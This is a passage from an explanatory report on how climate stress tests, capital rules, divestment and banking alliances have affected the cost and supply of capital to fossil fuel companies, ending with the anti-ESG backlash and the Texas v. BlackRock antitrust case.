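The figure of 10 basis points is approximate. De Bandt and colleagues inferred it for new borrowers by comparing all loans with loans to customers who had borrowed both before and after October 2021, so it also reflects customers who left. Multiplying their coefficient by the standard deviation in their loan data gives about 20 basis points, so the abstract may use a narrower measure of variation. When they allow for the earlier French pilot, the coefficient falls by almost three quarters, to the equivalent of 5 to 6 basis points, and the shift away from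 carbon-intensive existing customers disappears.

A count of loans gives more direct evidence of that shift. De Bandt and colleagues sorted borrowers into ten groups by carbon intensity. They estimate that the most intensive group's share of the tested banks' new loans fell from 9% to 2.5% after the test. The drop is large, but the calculation doesn't separate the test's effect from changes that affected heavy emitters at every bank. Inflation could have caused some of the drop, because the groups have fixed boundaries and higher prices raise a company's sales, which lowers its measured carbon intensity even if its emissions stay the same.

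Few small companies report their emissions, so the researchers estimated them by dividing each industry's total among its companies according to country, size and sales. A steelmaker with a new electric furnace can therefore get the same estimate as a rival that burns coal. The study is better at showing whether banks avoided dirty industries than whether they rewarded the cleaner companies within them.

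The 41 banks that had to project their losses didn't change their pricing noticeably more than the large banks that only answered questions and supplied data. Perhaps the simpler modules were enough to get a bank's attention. Or the test may not have caused the changes, since the ECB was also pressing large banks on climate risk in other ways at the time. De Bandt and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates may include the effect of that wider campaign.

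### How the three results fit together

A bank can cut its lending to heavy emitters and charge new borrowers among them more without changing the average spread. For example, a bank might lend €100 million each to three heavy emitters. Two are existing customers, who pay spreads of 2.6% and 3.4%, and the third is new and pays 3%, so the average is 3%. After a stress test, the bank drops the riskier existing customer, keeps the other's spread the same and charges the next new customer 3.4%. Heavy emitters now get a third less credit and new ones pay 40 basis points more, but the average spread is still 3%.

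This would explain how Gschossmann and colleagues could find less credit while de Bandt and colleagues found no average change in price.

The French result is harder to fit in because lending rose there. The most likely explanation is the type of borrower. A large company that takes syndicated loans may have a plan to cut its emissions and may bring in enough business that the bank wants to keep it as a client. A small haulier or foundry brings in less, and checking its plans may cost more than the loan earns. After a climate stress test, a bank could reasonably lend more to the large company and less to the small one. Gschossmann and colleagues found that small borrowers lost more credit, which supports this explanation.

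The exercises also differed in that the French one was voluntary and included long discussions with the supervisor, while the ECB's was compulsory and followed by deadlines for improvement. Still, some of the three results may be wrong. The credit register covers many more banks and borrowers than the syndicated loan data, so the reduction in credit after the ECB test is probably the better guide to what a compulsory test does.

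None of these results is specifically about fossil fuel companies. The emission-intensive industries also include cement, steel, farming and transport, and a bank could lend less to all of those while still financing oil.

### Replacement lenders and loan sales

Borrowers may find money elsewhere when tested banks withdraw. *Transparency and Real Effects of Climate Stress Tests for Banks* (Bischof, Giese and colleagues, 2025) covers 230 of the largest European banks and about 66,000 of their borrowers from 2017 to 2022. On average, the tests had no effect on borrowers. But banks with climate commitments restricted credit to high-risk companies, which then turned to banks with weaker commitments and lighter regulation.

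The committed banks also moved high-risk borrowers from long-term to short-term loans, according to Fair Observer's *How Banks Can Be Change Agents in Climate Consciousness*. A shorter loan lets the bank stop lending sooner if a government introduces a carbon tax, and the borrower has to refinance more often. For a power station that needs decades to pay for itself, frequent refinancing could matter more than a few extra basis points of interest.

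Other lenders have also filled in after ordinary stress tests, which can affect how much capital a bank needs. Research by Connolly, cited by De Bandt and colleagues, found that banks tested in the US after the 2008 financial crisis took part in fewer syndicated loans, but European banks and untested US banks replaced them. Most companies kept their access to credit. The exceptions were companies that depended heavily on banks that had failed the test.

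A bank can also improve its results by selling loans it has already made. In a securitisation, it bundles loans and sells investors the right to the repayments. *The Securitisation of Climate-Stressed Loans by European Banks* (2026) finds that banks with a lot of climate risk in their lending sold more of their climate-stressed loans this way before the ECB test, and that these loans became less likely to be sold afterwards. The bank looked safer to its supervisor, but the borrowers kept their money and the risk moved to investors who may have known less about it.

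### Capital surcharges on brown lending

Some campaigners want supervisors to make banks hold more capital against loans to fossil fuel companies. Bank capital is money from shareholders, which absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors suffer. Under the basic international rule, a bank needs capital equal to at least 8% of a loan's value multiplied by a risk weight. At a weight of 100%, a loan of €100 million requires €8 million of capital. Raising the weight to 150% would increase the requirement to €12 million.

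Suppose shareholders expect 10% and the bank's other funding costs 3%. The extra €4 million of capital then costs €280,000 a year, which the bank could recover by charging the borrower 28 basis points more. This is nearly three times the increase for new borrowers after the ECB test. The campaign group Finance Watch has proposed a much higher weight of 1,250% for finance for new fossil fuel projects. A bank would have to fund such a loan entirely with shareholders' money, and on the same assumptions the borrower would pay 6.4 percentage points more. (The true cost would be somewhat lower, because shareholders in a safer bank may accept a smaller return.)

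The usual argument for a surcharge is that banks underestimate transition risk because their models rely on data from a past without strict climate policy, and that they should hold capital now in case a carbon tax ruins many borrowers at once. *Accounting for climate transition risk in banks' capital requirements* (2024) gives this argument some support. In its simulation, transition risk adds only modestly to the losses banks would already suffer in a recession. But if high-carbon assets are at least 13% riskier than comparable ones, banks could all rush to sell them, and falling prices could turn a contained shock into a crisis even in good economic times.

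A surcharge justified in this way should match the size of the risk, and the losses estimated in stress tests so far have mostly been moderate. A larger surcharge would have to be justified by the aim of reducing emissions. Many supervisors would regard that as a job for governments, since their own mandate is to keep banks sound.

A surcharge might also fail to reduce emissions. Fuchs and colleagues cite a 2022 theoretical paper by Oehmke and Opp, who argue that higher capital requirements for carbon-intensive loans can crowd out green ones. For example, a bank with €80 million of capital and an 8% requirement can lend €1 billion, half to heavy emitters and half to clean companies. If the requirement for heavy emitters rises to 12%, those loans use €60 million of the capital, and the remaining €20 million supports only €250 million of clean lending. If the heavy emitters are still the more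 profitable customers, the bank will keep them and halve its clean lending. Oehmke and Opp find that a carbon tax reduces emissions more effectively. The tax applies to the emissions themselves, so a company can't avoid it by changing banks.

Brazil's experience suggests that replacement lending is a problem in practice too. Miguel, Pedraza and Ruiz-Ortega (2024) studied the capital requirements that Brazil's supervisor introduced for environmental risk. According to de Bandt and colleagues' summary of the results, large banks reduced their credit to exposed sectors, smaller banks made up part of the difference, and the sectors' output and emissions did not change significantly. A surcharge that applied equally to all banks would make such replacement harder, although bond buyers and investment funds could still provide financing.

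### Penalties and collateral

The ECB has begun to enforce its expectations on climate risk, though it has not imposed a general surcharge on brown loans. It set out those expectations in a guide in 2020. A review in 2022 found serious shortcomings, and the ECB gave each bank deadlines running to the end of 2024. It also warned that persistent failure could lead to periodic penalty payments, which accumulate until a bank complies.

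In November 2025 the ECB announced penalties of €187,650 for the Spanish bank Abanca, which had been late in properly assessing how far climate and environmental risks affected its business. The sum is trivial for a bank, though Abanca may have minded the publicity more. The penalties concerned only risk management, so Abanca would have owed nothing if it had assessed its loans to heavy emitters on time and kept them all.

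The ECB is also working to bring climate into its stress tests. Djekic, Gattinoni and colleagues (2025) added the network's scenarios to the results of the 2025 EU-wide stress test, as a starting point for including climate risk routinely. These tests can influence how much capital supervisors ask a bank to hold, so climate losses might eventually affect that amount without a separate surcharge.

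The ECB can also influence the cost of finance through the collateral it accepts. A bank that borrows from the central bank must pledge assets as security, and it can borrow somewhat less than they are worth. In July 2025 the ECB announced a "climate factor", due to take effect in the second half of 2026, that would lower the value it assigns to some corporate bonds. The reduction depends on the issuer's industry, the issuer's exposure to the transition and the bond's remaining term.

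If the factor reduced the collateral value of a €100 million bond from €90 million to €88 million, for example, a bank could borrow €2 million less against it. Banks might then want a slightly higher return for holding the bond. The measure covers tradable bonds from non-financial companies but not ordinary bank loans, which smaller coal companies in particular depend on.

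## What fossil fuel companies paid for capital and how they responded

Several of these tools can affect an oil company at once. In the same year, an endowment may sell its shares in the company and a French bank may stop lending to it, while the oil price doubles or halves. Its managers care about the return that shareholders and lenders require after all these changes. The clearest change for coal companies is that many found it hard to borrow at all. Researchers still disagree about whether capital became more expensive for oil and gas companies, and the world's largest banks provided as much fossil fuel finance in 2025 as in 2021.

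### The carbon premium

If investors demand a higher return from heavy emitters, those companies' shares should earn more on average. Economists call this difference a carbon premium. Bolton and Kacperczyk started much of the debate about it when they found higher share returns among the companies in their data with higher total emissions. They interpreted the extra return as payment for carbon risk, such as the chance of a future carbon tax.

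*Are carbon emissions associated with stock returns?* (Aswani, Raghunandan and Rajgopal, 2024) re-examined the data and concluded that the result depends on how researchers measure emissions. Many companies don't disclose their emissions, so data vendors estimate them. Returns were correlated with these estimates but not with the emissions that companies disclosed.

A vendor's emissions estimates can make a carbon premium appear where none exists. Suppose the vendor assumes that every steelmaker emits 500 tonnes per $1 million of sales. If a steelmaker's sales grow from $1 billion to $1.2 billion, its estimated emissions rise from 500,000 tonnes to 600,000, even if it has just installed a cleaner furnace. Its share price probably rises too, because of the sales growth. The data then show higher emissions alongside a higher return, even though investors ignored carbon.

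Aswani and colleagues also found that the correlation holds for total tonnes but not for emissions intensity. Investors worried about a carbon tax might look at total tonnes, since the tax would apply to them. But total tonnes also reflect a company's size, and funds that screen for emissions mostly use intensity. Bolton and Kacperczyk defended their findings in the same journal, and Aswani and colleagues replied, but the exchange didn't settle the matter.

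Zhang argues that the premium disappears when researchers use only the emissions data that investors had at the time. Companies publish a year's emissions well after the year has ended, so a study that compares 2019 emissions with 2019 returns assumes that investors knew figures nobody had yet published. Because emissions tend to grow with sales, such a study may again be measuring the effect of good sales.

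The same problem affects *The Carbon Premium* (2024), which applies a difference-in-differences method to companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. Each 1% increase in a company's direct emissions was associated with an extra return of 0.076%. The estimate for emissions from purchased energy was larger, at 0.111%, but statistically insignificant. The paper treats the first figure as a risk premium. But a company's share price should fall at first if investors begin to demand a higher return because its emissions have risen. A price that rises along with emissions looks more like a response to strong sales.

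Crosignani, Osambela and Pritsker (2024), economists in the US Federal Reserve system, tried to allow for that initial fall. If investors demand a higher return for holding high-emitting companies, a company that turns out dirtier than expected loses value immediately and gives its shareholders the higher return only afterwards. A test that mixes the two periods can miss this premium because the fall and the later gain offset each other. After separating the periods, Crosignani and colleagues find that investors do demand a premium for emissions intensity, but that its size comes largely from a few industries with "super emitters". This seems plausible, since an investor can identify a few extremely dirty industries more easily than rank the whole market by carbon.

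### Why past returns can mislead

All these studies infer required returns (what shareholders asked for in advance) from realised returns (what they actually earned). In the short run the two can move in opposite directions. If investors in the share that pays 8 a year and costs 100 become less worried and accept a return of 7.5%, its price rises to 106.67. Anyone who held it that year earned 8 in dividends and 6.67 from the higher price, a return of almost 15%. If investors instead become more worried and want 8.5%, the price falls to 94.12 and the year's return is only 2.1%.

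Targeted shares do badly in the years when a campaign succeeds, so high returns on oil shares could mean either that investors demand a premium for holding them or that they have stopped demanding one.

The average difference in returns between brown and green shares takes far too long to settle. Suppose brown shares return 1 percentage point a year more than green ones on average, and the difference has a standard deviation of 10 points from year to year. After n years, the standard error of the average is 10/√n points, so it would take 400 years for the 1-point gap to reach twice its standard error, the usual threshold for statistical significance.

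### What managers believe they pay

*Climate Capitalists* (Gormsen, Huber and Oh, 2024) uses companies' own estimates of their cost of capital instead of share returns. Managers sometimes mention these estimates on their regular conference calls with investors and analysts. The researchers collected the figures by hand and matched them with ratings of how green each company was. According to Columbia Business School, where Oh teaches, the calls came from US and European companies between 2002 and 2023.

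Before 2016, green and brown companies reported the same cost of capital. After investors and governments became more concerned about the climate, green companies reported a cost about 1 percentage point lower on average than brown companies did. Raising the cost of capital from 8% to 9% reduces the present value of a payment due in thirty years by 24%, which is large enough to change decisions.

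Managers may be wrong about what investors require, because nobody can observe the cost of equity directly and companies calculate it in different ways. Academics don't agree on whether green companies have a lower cost of capital. In a survey that Gormsen and colleagues present, 21% said they did, 23% said they didn't, and 55% were unsure. But managers' estimates matter even if they are wrong, because managers use them to decide which projects to build.

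The gap seems to have opened mainly because green capital became cheaper. In a July 2024 draft, Gormsen and colleagues write that greener companies' cost of capital fell "disproportionately" after 2016. If, for example, both groups started with a hurdle rate of 9%, and green companies now use 7.5% and brown ones 8.5%, the gap would be 1 percentage point. But the brown companies' rate would still be lower than before, so an oil project that was worth building in 2015 would still be worth building.

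Cheaper capital for green companies can still hurt brown ones indirectly. BFI's *Climate Capitalists* (2024), a University of Chicago summary of the research, describes two ways this could happen. Green companies can cut their prices and take customers from brown ones, but only if customers see the products as substitutes. Cheap wind power can displace coal power but not jet fuel. Managers can also shift money towards greener projects within a company because these now have to earn a lower return.

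Some large energy companies, including Shell and BP, apply a lower cost of capital to renewables than to the rest of their business. This may partly reflect ordinary risk, because a wind farm with a long fixed-price contract is a safer investment than an oil field. But Gormsen and colleagues find that some companies began making the distinction only after sustainable investing became popular, which suggests that risk isn't the whole explanation.

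### Interest rates on coal, oil and gas

Lenders write the interest rate into the loan contract, so the cost of debt is easier to observe than the return shareholders require. For coal, however, interest rates provide little information, because they exist only for companies that banks still lend to.

Oil and gas companies have mostly kept their access to credit, so their interest rates are more informative. Banks' climate pledges seem to have changed these rates very little. The estimates already described are about 10 basis points on a 5% loan for heavy emitters in general, and 24 basis points, with an upper limit of 55, for mining, which includes oil and gas.

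If half of an oil company's capital is debt, an extra 10 to 55 basis points of interest raises its cost of capital by 5 to 28 basis points. Berk and van Binsbergen estimate that share sales would add 0.44 basis points to the cost of equity. Yet the managers' figures show a gap of about 100 basis points.

Several explanations could reconcile these numbers. The estimates for loans isolate the effect of the banks' pledges, whereas the managers' gap includes everything that distinguishes green from brown companies. Shareholders may also want compensation for transition risk, which the formula for share sales leaves out. And if the gap comes mostly from cheaper green capital, there is no reason to expect it to appear in what brown companies pay for loans.

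The length of a loan also indicates how worried the lender is, since a bank that fears a carbon tax would rather be repaid before the tax arrives. Banking on Climate Chaos (2026), an annual report by a coalition of campaign groups, found that fossil fuel companies had close to $8 billion of corporate loans that mature after 2050. One of these, a $1.7 billion loan to Remal Energy led by the British bank Standard Chartered, runs until May 2053. Loans this long are a tiny part of the total, but at least some lenders evidently expect their borrowers to survive the transition.

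### Whether expensive capital makes polluters dirtier

Hartzmark and Shue (2026) argue in *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing* that a polluter with a higher cost of capital will often pollute more for each dollar of sales, because cleaner production tends to cost money now and pay off later. Campaigners generally assume that such a polluter will do less harm.

Suppose a cement maker can keep its old kiln or build a cleaner one. The old kiln earns 8 next year and the same every year after that. The clean kiln earns only 5 next year, but its earnings grow by 3% a year. In Hartzmark and Shue's model, the value of a project is its first payment divided by the cost of capital minus the growth rate:

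- at 8%: old kiln 8/0.08 = 100; clean kiln 5/(0.08 − 0.03) = 100;
- at 10%: old kiln 8/0.10 = 80; clean kiln 5/(0.10 − 0.03) = 71.

At 8% the company has no preference, but at 10% it keeps the old kiln. A company close to bankruptcy has even more reason to choose whatever brings in cash soonest.

Cheaper capital for green companies doesn't make up for this, because they have so little pollution to cut. The insurer Travelers emitted 33,477 tonnes in 2021, while Martin Marietta, which supplies building materials, emitted about 5.1 million. Even if Travelers stopped emitting altogether, the reduction would be smaller than a 1% cut by Martin Marietta.

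Hartzmark and Shue measured the effect using companies' emissions per dollar of revenue from 2002 to 2020, counting both direct emissions and those from the energy the companies bought. They called the dirtiest fifth of companies brown and the cleanest fifth green, and estimated each company's cost of capital from its share price and forecast earnings. When their cost of capital rose by 1 percentage point, brown companies emitted an extra 6.2 tonnes per $1 million of revenue, while green companies' emissions changed little. Brown companies that fell into financial distress emitted about 40 to 75 tonnes more per $1 million of revenue.

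Bad business conditions could raise both a company's cost of capital and its emissions per dollar, so Hartzmark and Shue looked for changes in the cost of capital with another cause. In some years investors are unusually keen on dividends, which pushes up the share prices of companies that pay high dividends. In those years, brown companies with high dividends cut their emissions per $1 million by 43 tonnes more than other brown companies did. Because these companies had especially high emissions, this was a reduction of only 2.6%.

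A higher cost of capital also seems to add little to what brown companies already emit. Hartzmark and Shue's averages imply about 1,300 tonnes per $1 million of revenue, so an extra 6.2 tonnes raises emissions per dollar of revenue by about 0.5%. If the same rise in the cost of capital shrinks a company by more than 0.5%, its total emissions fall. Hartzmark and Shue accept that a large enough rise in the cost of capital will shrink any company and eventually close it. They consider the strategy counterproductive for investors who want cleaner production, but not for those who just want less production.

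Dividing emissions by revenue creates another problem. When the price of oil or cement falls, a company earns less per barrel or tonne, so its emissions per dollar rise even if nothing has changed at the plant. Hartzmark and Shue address a related concern by following companies for five years, and they find larger effects than after one year, but a price slump that lasts for years could still distort that result. The dividend test is less vulnerable because falling prices should affect brown companies with high and low dividends alike.

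Most of the changes in the cost of capital that Hartzmark and Shue study had nothing to do with climate-minded investors. A boycott differs from an ordinary rise in the cost of capital if the company can end it by cutting emissions. Hartzmark and Shue reply that sustainable funds have offered polluters little reward for doing so. The funds favour large percentage cuts, which are easiest for companies that emit very little, and they avoid even the cleanest companies in dirty industries.

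The study leaves out most of the damage from fossil fuel producers, because it doesn't count emissions from customers burning the fuel. An oil company that pumped 10% less oil but used leakier equipment would look worse on this measure, although the climate would probably benefit.

The effect of a higher cost of capital also depends on what the company is choosing between. It favours keeping an old kiln over building a new one, but it also discourages new coal-fired power stations, which cost a lot to build and take decades to pay off. Offshore wind is at least as sensitive to the cost of capital. In late 2023, the Danish wind developer Ørsted cancelled two projects off New Jersey and wrote off $4 billion. Its head of US operations blamed rising interest rates and said that each extra percentage point on the company's cost of capital added $16 to $20 to the price of its power. A general rise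 in interest rates therefore hurts clean energy badly, but a higher rate for coal alone would not.

The bank studies only partly fit Hartzmark and Shue's theory. Kacperczyk and Peydró found that heavy emitters shrank after losing credit while their emissions stayed the same, which means they emitted more for their size. But Green and Vallee found that coal plants with more exposed owners closed or ran for fewer hours, with almost no change in emissions per unit of electricity. A coal plant's owner has few ways to make it slightly cleaner, so the main decision is whether to run it.

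### Selling the dirty plant

A company can sell a polluting plant instead of cleaning it up or closing it. *Sustainability or Greenwashing* (Duchin, Gao and Xu, 2025) found that companies sold polluting industrial plants in response to environmental pressure, and that pollution did not decline after the sales. The buyers faced less pressure. Many were the seller's suppliers, customers or joint-venture partners, so the seller could sell a plant and keep the business connected to it.

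The sellers benefited anyway. They talked about their sustainable policies on later conference calls, got better ESG ratings and spent less on complying with environmental rules. In a summary for the Cato Institute, a US think tank, Duchin and colleagues add that most of these patterns appeared only in sales of polluting plants, which makes them less likely to be a general result of selling plants.

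A campaign that raises the cost of capital for some owners could encourage them to sell plants to owners it doesn't reach. Suppose a plant earns 9 a year indefinitely. It is worth 90 to an owner whose cost of capital is 10%, but 112.5 to one whose cost is 8%. Both gain from a sale at 100, and the plant keeps running. A wider gap between their costs of capital increases their combined gain, so pressure on only some owners partly undermines the campaign.

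The buyers often also need banks. Banking on Climate Chaos counts $52 billion in acquisition finance for fossil fuel companies from the world's 65 largest banks in 2025. In one deal, the Spanish bank Santander helped the investment firm Blackstone buy Hill Top, a gas-fired power station in Pennsylvania. Blackstone wanted the plant because of electricity demand from AI data centres.

### Replacement capital

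State-owned companies are the hardest for campaigners to reach, because they can turn to their own governments as well as foreign banks. Abu Dhabi's national oil company raised $19.9 billion through banks in 2025, about four times as much as the year before, partly because of an $11 billion deal to develop an offshore gas field. In China, both the lender and the borrower are often outside the reach of Western campaigns. About 86% of Chinese banks' fossil fuel finance in 2025 went to Chinese companies. Chinese companies also received more than 80% of the money that the 65 largest banks provided to companies opening coal mines or building coal-fired power stations.

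Bond investors also replace bank money. When a bank underwrites a bond, it helps the company sell the bond to investors, who provide most of the money. Loans made up a clear majority of the large banks' fossil fuel finance in 2022, but by 2025 the split between loans and bonds was nearly even. A bank that shifts from lending to underwriting lends less to oil companies without reducing the amount they raise. Whether the companies pay more depends on the interest rate bond investors require.

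Private credit, meaning loans from investment funds rather than banks, is harder to track because the terms are rarely public. It has probably played a limited role in coal, since Green and Vallee found only slight signs that lenders other than banks replaced the lost loans. Their data end in 2021, though, and these funds may have become more important since. If a fund replaces a bank loan but charges more, the borrower's cost of capital still rises.

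The simplest replacement for outside capital is a company's own profit, which no financier can withhold. Saudi Aramco raised $13 billion through banks in 2022, only $545 million in 2023 and $16.9 billion in 2024. These figures don't show why it raised so little in 2023, but lenders have limited power over a company that can go a year with almost no new financing from them.

High fuel prices make companies less dependent on outside capital. In 2026, the war on Iran and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz drove up oil and gas prices and brought producers large profits. Campaigners therefore have the least influence over oil companies when drilling is most profitable. Coal companies with small profits and large debts lacked this independence in the years Green and Vallee studied.

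### Adding up the banks' finance

The best-known totals for fossil fuel finance come from Banking on Climate Chaos. For the 65 largest banks they are:

| Year | All fossil fuel finance | Part that went to companies expanding fossil fuels |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $906 billion | $445 billion |
| 2022 | $804 billion | $412 billion |
| 2023 | $727 billion | $354 billion |
| 2024 | $843 billion | $400 billion |
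| 2025 | $906 billion | $508 billion |

Fossil fuel finance rose by nearly 8% in 2025 and by about a quarter over 2024 and 2025 combined, returning to its 2021 level. The coalition doesn't adjust its figures for inflation. US consumer prices rose by nearly a fifth between 2021 and 2025, so the 2025 total was still roughly 15% below the 2021 total in real terms.

According to Banking on Climate Chaos' *Research Methodology FAQ* (2026), these totals count what banks commit in a given year, whether or not the company uses the money, and count it again whenever the banks renew the deal. The totals also include bonds and shares that banks help to sell. The coalition multiplies each deal's value by the fraction of the company's business that is in fossil fuels, and leaves out deals labelled green.

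Suppose a power company gets 60% of its revenue from fossil fuels and renews a $1 billion credit line every year. Each renewal adds $600 million to the total, which comes to $3 billion over five years, even if the company never borrows any money. The totals therefore measure how much business banks did with the industry, and are much larger than the new money it received.

Some banks object to including such credit lines because the borrower may never use them. The coalition replies that a guaranteed line is valuable even if unused, because it makes a company more creditworthy and helps it get through a bad year. Both points are reasonable, and the dispute matters because credit lines make up almost 40% of the finance the coalition counts. But credit lines don't explain the increase in 2025. They fell by $7 billion that year, while term loans, which pay out a lump sum, rose by $53 billion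 and bonds rose by $31 billion. Without credit lines, the total would have risen by roughly 13% instead of 8%.

The figures for individual banks are less reliable than the total. When nobody has reported how much each bank contributed to a deal, the coalition estimates it from the fees or divides the deal by a formula. If ten banks share a loan and two of them lead it, the formula assigns about 17% of the loan to each leader and about 8% to each of the others, whatever they actually lent. Banks have two weeks to check their figures before publication, but the coalition decides whether to change anything.

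The expansion column is also easy to misread, because it counts all of an expanding company's fossil fuel finance, including loans that only refinance old debts. A company counts as expanding if, for example, it is developing a pipeline or has recently spent money on exploration. Just 4.2% of the deals in 2025 were purely project finance, so nobody outside the companies can tell what most of the money paid for. The small share of project finance also limits the effect of bank policies that exclude only that type of deal.

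Bloomberg's *Banks Notch Higher Fees From Green Bonds Than Fossil Fuel Debt* (2026) reports that banks earned about $3.7 billion from climate-related loans and bonds in 2025, compared with $2.9 billion from oil, gas and coal. In 2020 they had earned almost twice as much from fossil fuels as from green projects. These figures are compatible with the coalition's, because banks can do more green business without doing less fossil fuel business.

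These totals don't show why finance rose or fell. The drop in 2022 and 2023 came soon after many banks had joined the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, but Russia's invasion of Ukraine had also raised energy prices, which left many producers with less need to borrow, and interest rates were rising. Part of the recovery came from a few large borrowers. Venture Global, a US exporter of liquefied natural gas, raised $28 billion more in 2025 than in 2024, counting all of the roughly 2,000 banks in the coalition's wider data.

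The coalition sees a link between weaker policies and increased finance, because JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs and Royal Bank of Canada all relaxed their rules in 2025 and did more fossil fuel business. Yet it also reports that many of the banks that cut this finance most had weakened their commitments. To separate a bank's choices from its customers' needs, as Green and Vallee did, researchers would need data on individual deals, which the coalition's licences from commercial data providers forbid it to publish.

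## The anti-ESG backlash and the alliance exits

JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs and Royal Bank of Canada had all just left the Net-Zero Banking Alliance when they relaxed their fossil fuel rules in 2025. They left during a campaign against ESG that Republican state officials in the US had started in about 2021 and that the federal government joined in 2025. By the end of that year, the climate alliances for insurers and banks had closed, and the one for asset managers had dropped its central promise. It is much less clear whether fossil fuel companies got more money as a result.

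### Four sources of pressure

The most serious threat was antitrust law, which forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict trade. A bank can generally decide on its own to stop lending to coal companies, but it may be breaking the law if it agrees with rival banks that they will all stop, and US courts can triple the damages.

A strict rule that binds every member of an alliance is the hardest for borrowers to get around, but it also looks the most like a cartel. The Net-Zero Banking Alliance let its members choose their own targets, which made the alliance easier to defend in court but left members free to lend as before.

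State anti-boycott laws threatened financial firms with the loss of public business, such as managing pension money, holding state cash and selling state bonds. The laws deny some or all of this work to companies that an official judges to be boycotting fossil fuels. In 2022 West Virginia's treasurer barred five firms, including BlackRock and JPMorgan Chase, from state banking contracts. He left U.S. Bancorp off the list after it dropped its restrictions on financing coal.

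Critics also charged that asset managers who pursued climate goals with clients' savings were breaching their duty to put clients' financial interests first. In January 2025 a federal judge in Texas ruled for Bryan Spence, an American Airlines pilot who had sued over the airline's retirement plan. The judge found that the airline had been disloyal to its staff by letting BlackRock's climate aims influence the plan. The savings were in ordinary index funds, and the dispute was about how BlackRock voted the funds' shares. In September 2025 the judge awarded no damages because the staff had not proved a financial loss, but the case still gave employers a reason to prefer managers without climate commitments.

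After Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, federal agencies withdrew from international climate work. Some banks had signed climate pledges partly to prepare for stricter supervision, so the withdrawal removed one of the benefits of a pledge. In August 2025 Trump ordered regulators to look for banks that had turned away customers because of their politics, religion or lawful business, which made it riskier for a bank to keep a published policy of refusing to finance coal.

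### From the insurers to the banks

Munich Re quit the Net-Zero Insurance Alliance in March 2023, saying it could hardly pursue climate goals jointly with other insurers without antitrust risk. In May, 23 state attorneys general wrote to the members asking about possible legal violations, and within weeks AXA, Allianz, Swiss Re and several others had left. The alliance closed in 2024. Insurers were especially exposed to pressure from the states because US states regulate them directly. An insurer's refusal to cover a project can also do more damage than a bank's refusal to finance it, since a mine may be unable to operate without insurance even if it has plenty of money.

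Climate Action 100+, an investor group that presses the largest emitters to change, lost some of its biggest members in February 2024. The asset management arms of JPMorgan and State Street left, as did the bond investor Pimco, and BlackRock moved its membership to its international business. The group had recently begun asking members to push companies for emission cuts rather than mainly for disclosure. State Street said the new requirements conflicted with its independence in voting. Political pressure was also rising, but the timing suggests that some investors were willing to belong only while membership required little of them.

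The banks stayed in their alliance until the end of 2024:

| Banks that left the NZBA | When |
|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs, Wells Fargo, Citigroup, Bank of America | December 2024 |
| Morgan Stanley, JPMorgan Chase | January 2025 |
| The six largest Canadian banks | January 2025 |
| Sumitomo Mitsui, MUFG, Nomura and other Japanese banks | from March 2025 |
| HSBC, Barclays, UBS | July and August 2025 |

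Goldman Sachs was the first US bank to leave the alliance, on 6 December, a month after Trump's election and nine days after Texas and other states sued three asset managers over coal. Canadian and Japanese banks had less to fear from US state officials, but the largest do a lot of business in the United States. Each departure also gave the remaining banks less reason to stay. When Barclays left, it said the alliance no longer had the membership to support the bank's transition.

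In April 2025, the remaining members relaxed the requirement to align their lending with a 1.5°C limit on global warming, changing the limit to "well below" 2°C. The large European banks left anyway. On 27 August, the alliance's steering group asked members to vote on ending membership and keeping only the guidance on how to set targets (Net-Zero Banking Alliance, 2025). Members agreed, and the alliance closed immediately, as Jessop (2025) reported on 3 October in *Net-Zero Banking Alliance Folds After Mass Exodus by Members*. The guidance is still public, so banks can still use it.

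The Net Zero Asset Managers initiative survived in a weaker form. Vanguard left in December 2022. The initiative suspended its activities in January 2025, days after BlackRock left, and spent months consulting its members. It then stopped asking them to align their portfolios with net zero by 2050, according to Bloomberg Law's *Net Zero Group for Asset Managers Walks Back Membership Goals* (2025). The initiative attributed the change to "jurisdictional realities", presumably meaning the United States.

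### Texas v. BlackRock

The lawsuit that preceded Goldman's exit is the main test of the antitrust argument. Texas and twelve other states allege that BlackRock, State Street and Vanguard used their shares in competing US coal companies to make them produce less coal. By the states' count, the three firms together owned roughly 30% of Peabody Energy, one of the largest of those companies.

Suppose coal companies together sell 100 million tonnes a year at $40 a tonne, and each tonne costs $30 to produce. Their combined profit is $1 billion. If they all cut production by 10% and the price rises to $45, they earn $15 on each of 90 million tonnes, or $1.35 billion. A company that cut production alone would lose sales to its rivals. An investor with a large stake in every company gains if they all cut production together, while power companies and their customers pay higher prices.

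The states rely on two federal laws. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade, so the states have to prove that the three firms had one. Section 7 of the Clayton Act forbids buying shares where the effect may be "substantially to lessen competition", but it exempts investors who buy only to invest. The industry worries about the Clayton Act claim because every broad index fund owns shares in competing companies. SIFMA's *State of Texas, et al. v. BlackRock, et. al* (2025), a summary of a court brief by the US securities industry's trade group, presents the issue as whether a passive investor can break the law merely by owning shares in competitors.

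The asset managers asked the court to dismiss the case. They argued that the states had not shown any lessening of competition and that the exemption for passive investors protected them, according to A&O Shearman's *Eastern District Of Texas Denies Motion To Dismiss Coordinated Stewardship Complaint* (2025). The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforce federal antitrust law, filed a statement supporting the states.

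Judge Jeremy Kernodle let the antitrust claims proceed in August 2025, though he dismissed some consumer protection claims. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *Shareholder Engagement Considerations in light of Texas v. Blackrock* (2025), he relied on allegations that the three firms had joined climate initiatives, made similar public commitments, talked to coal companies' managers and voted the same way on disclosure. At that stage a judge asks only whether the allegations, if true, could amount to a violation. OK Energy Today's *BlackRock loses bid to have ESG lawsuits by Oklahoma Texas and other* (2025) quotes Kernodle's warning that the states "may ultimately be unable to prove" an agreement that harmed competition.

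The asset managers deny that they worked together or directly tried to limit coal output. Voting for better disclosure is indeed quite different from ordering a mine to close. The states also have to separate any effect the asset managers had from the effects of cheap gas and flat electricity demand. Researchers who study divestment face the same problem, but the states have access to the firms' internal documents.

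Vanguard settled in February 2026 for $29.5 million and promised not to direct companies' strategies, nominate directors, submit shareholder proposals or threaten to sell shares to influence a company. According to Kelley Drye's *Vanguard Settles 13-State ESG Antitrust Suit* (2026), Vanguard must also let investors in funds holding at least half of its US equity fund assets choose how their shares are voted, and must help the states with their case against the other two firms. Vanguard did not admit wrongdoing, according to a press report reposted in Instapundit's *Don’t Mess with Texas*. The payment is small for a company that manages $12 trillion, but the promises rule out most of the methods that advocates of shareholder voice recommend.

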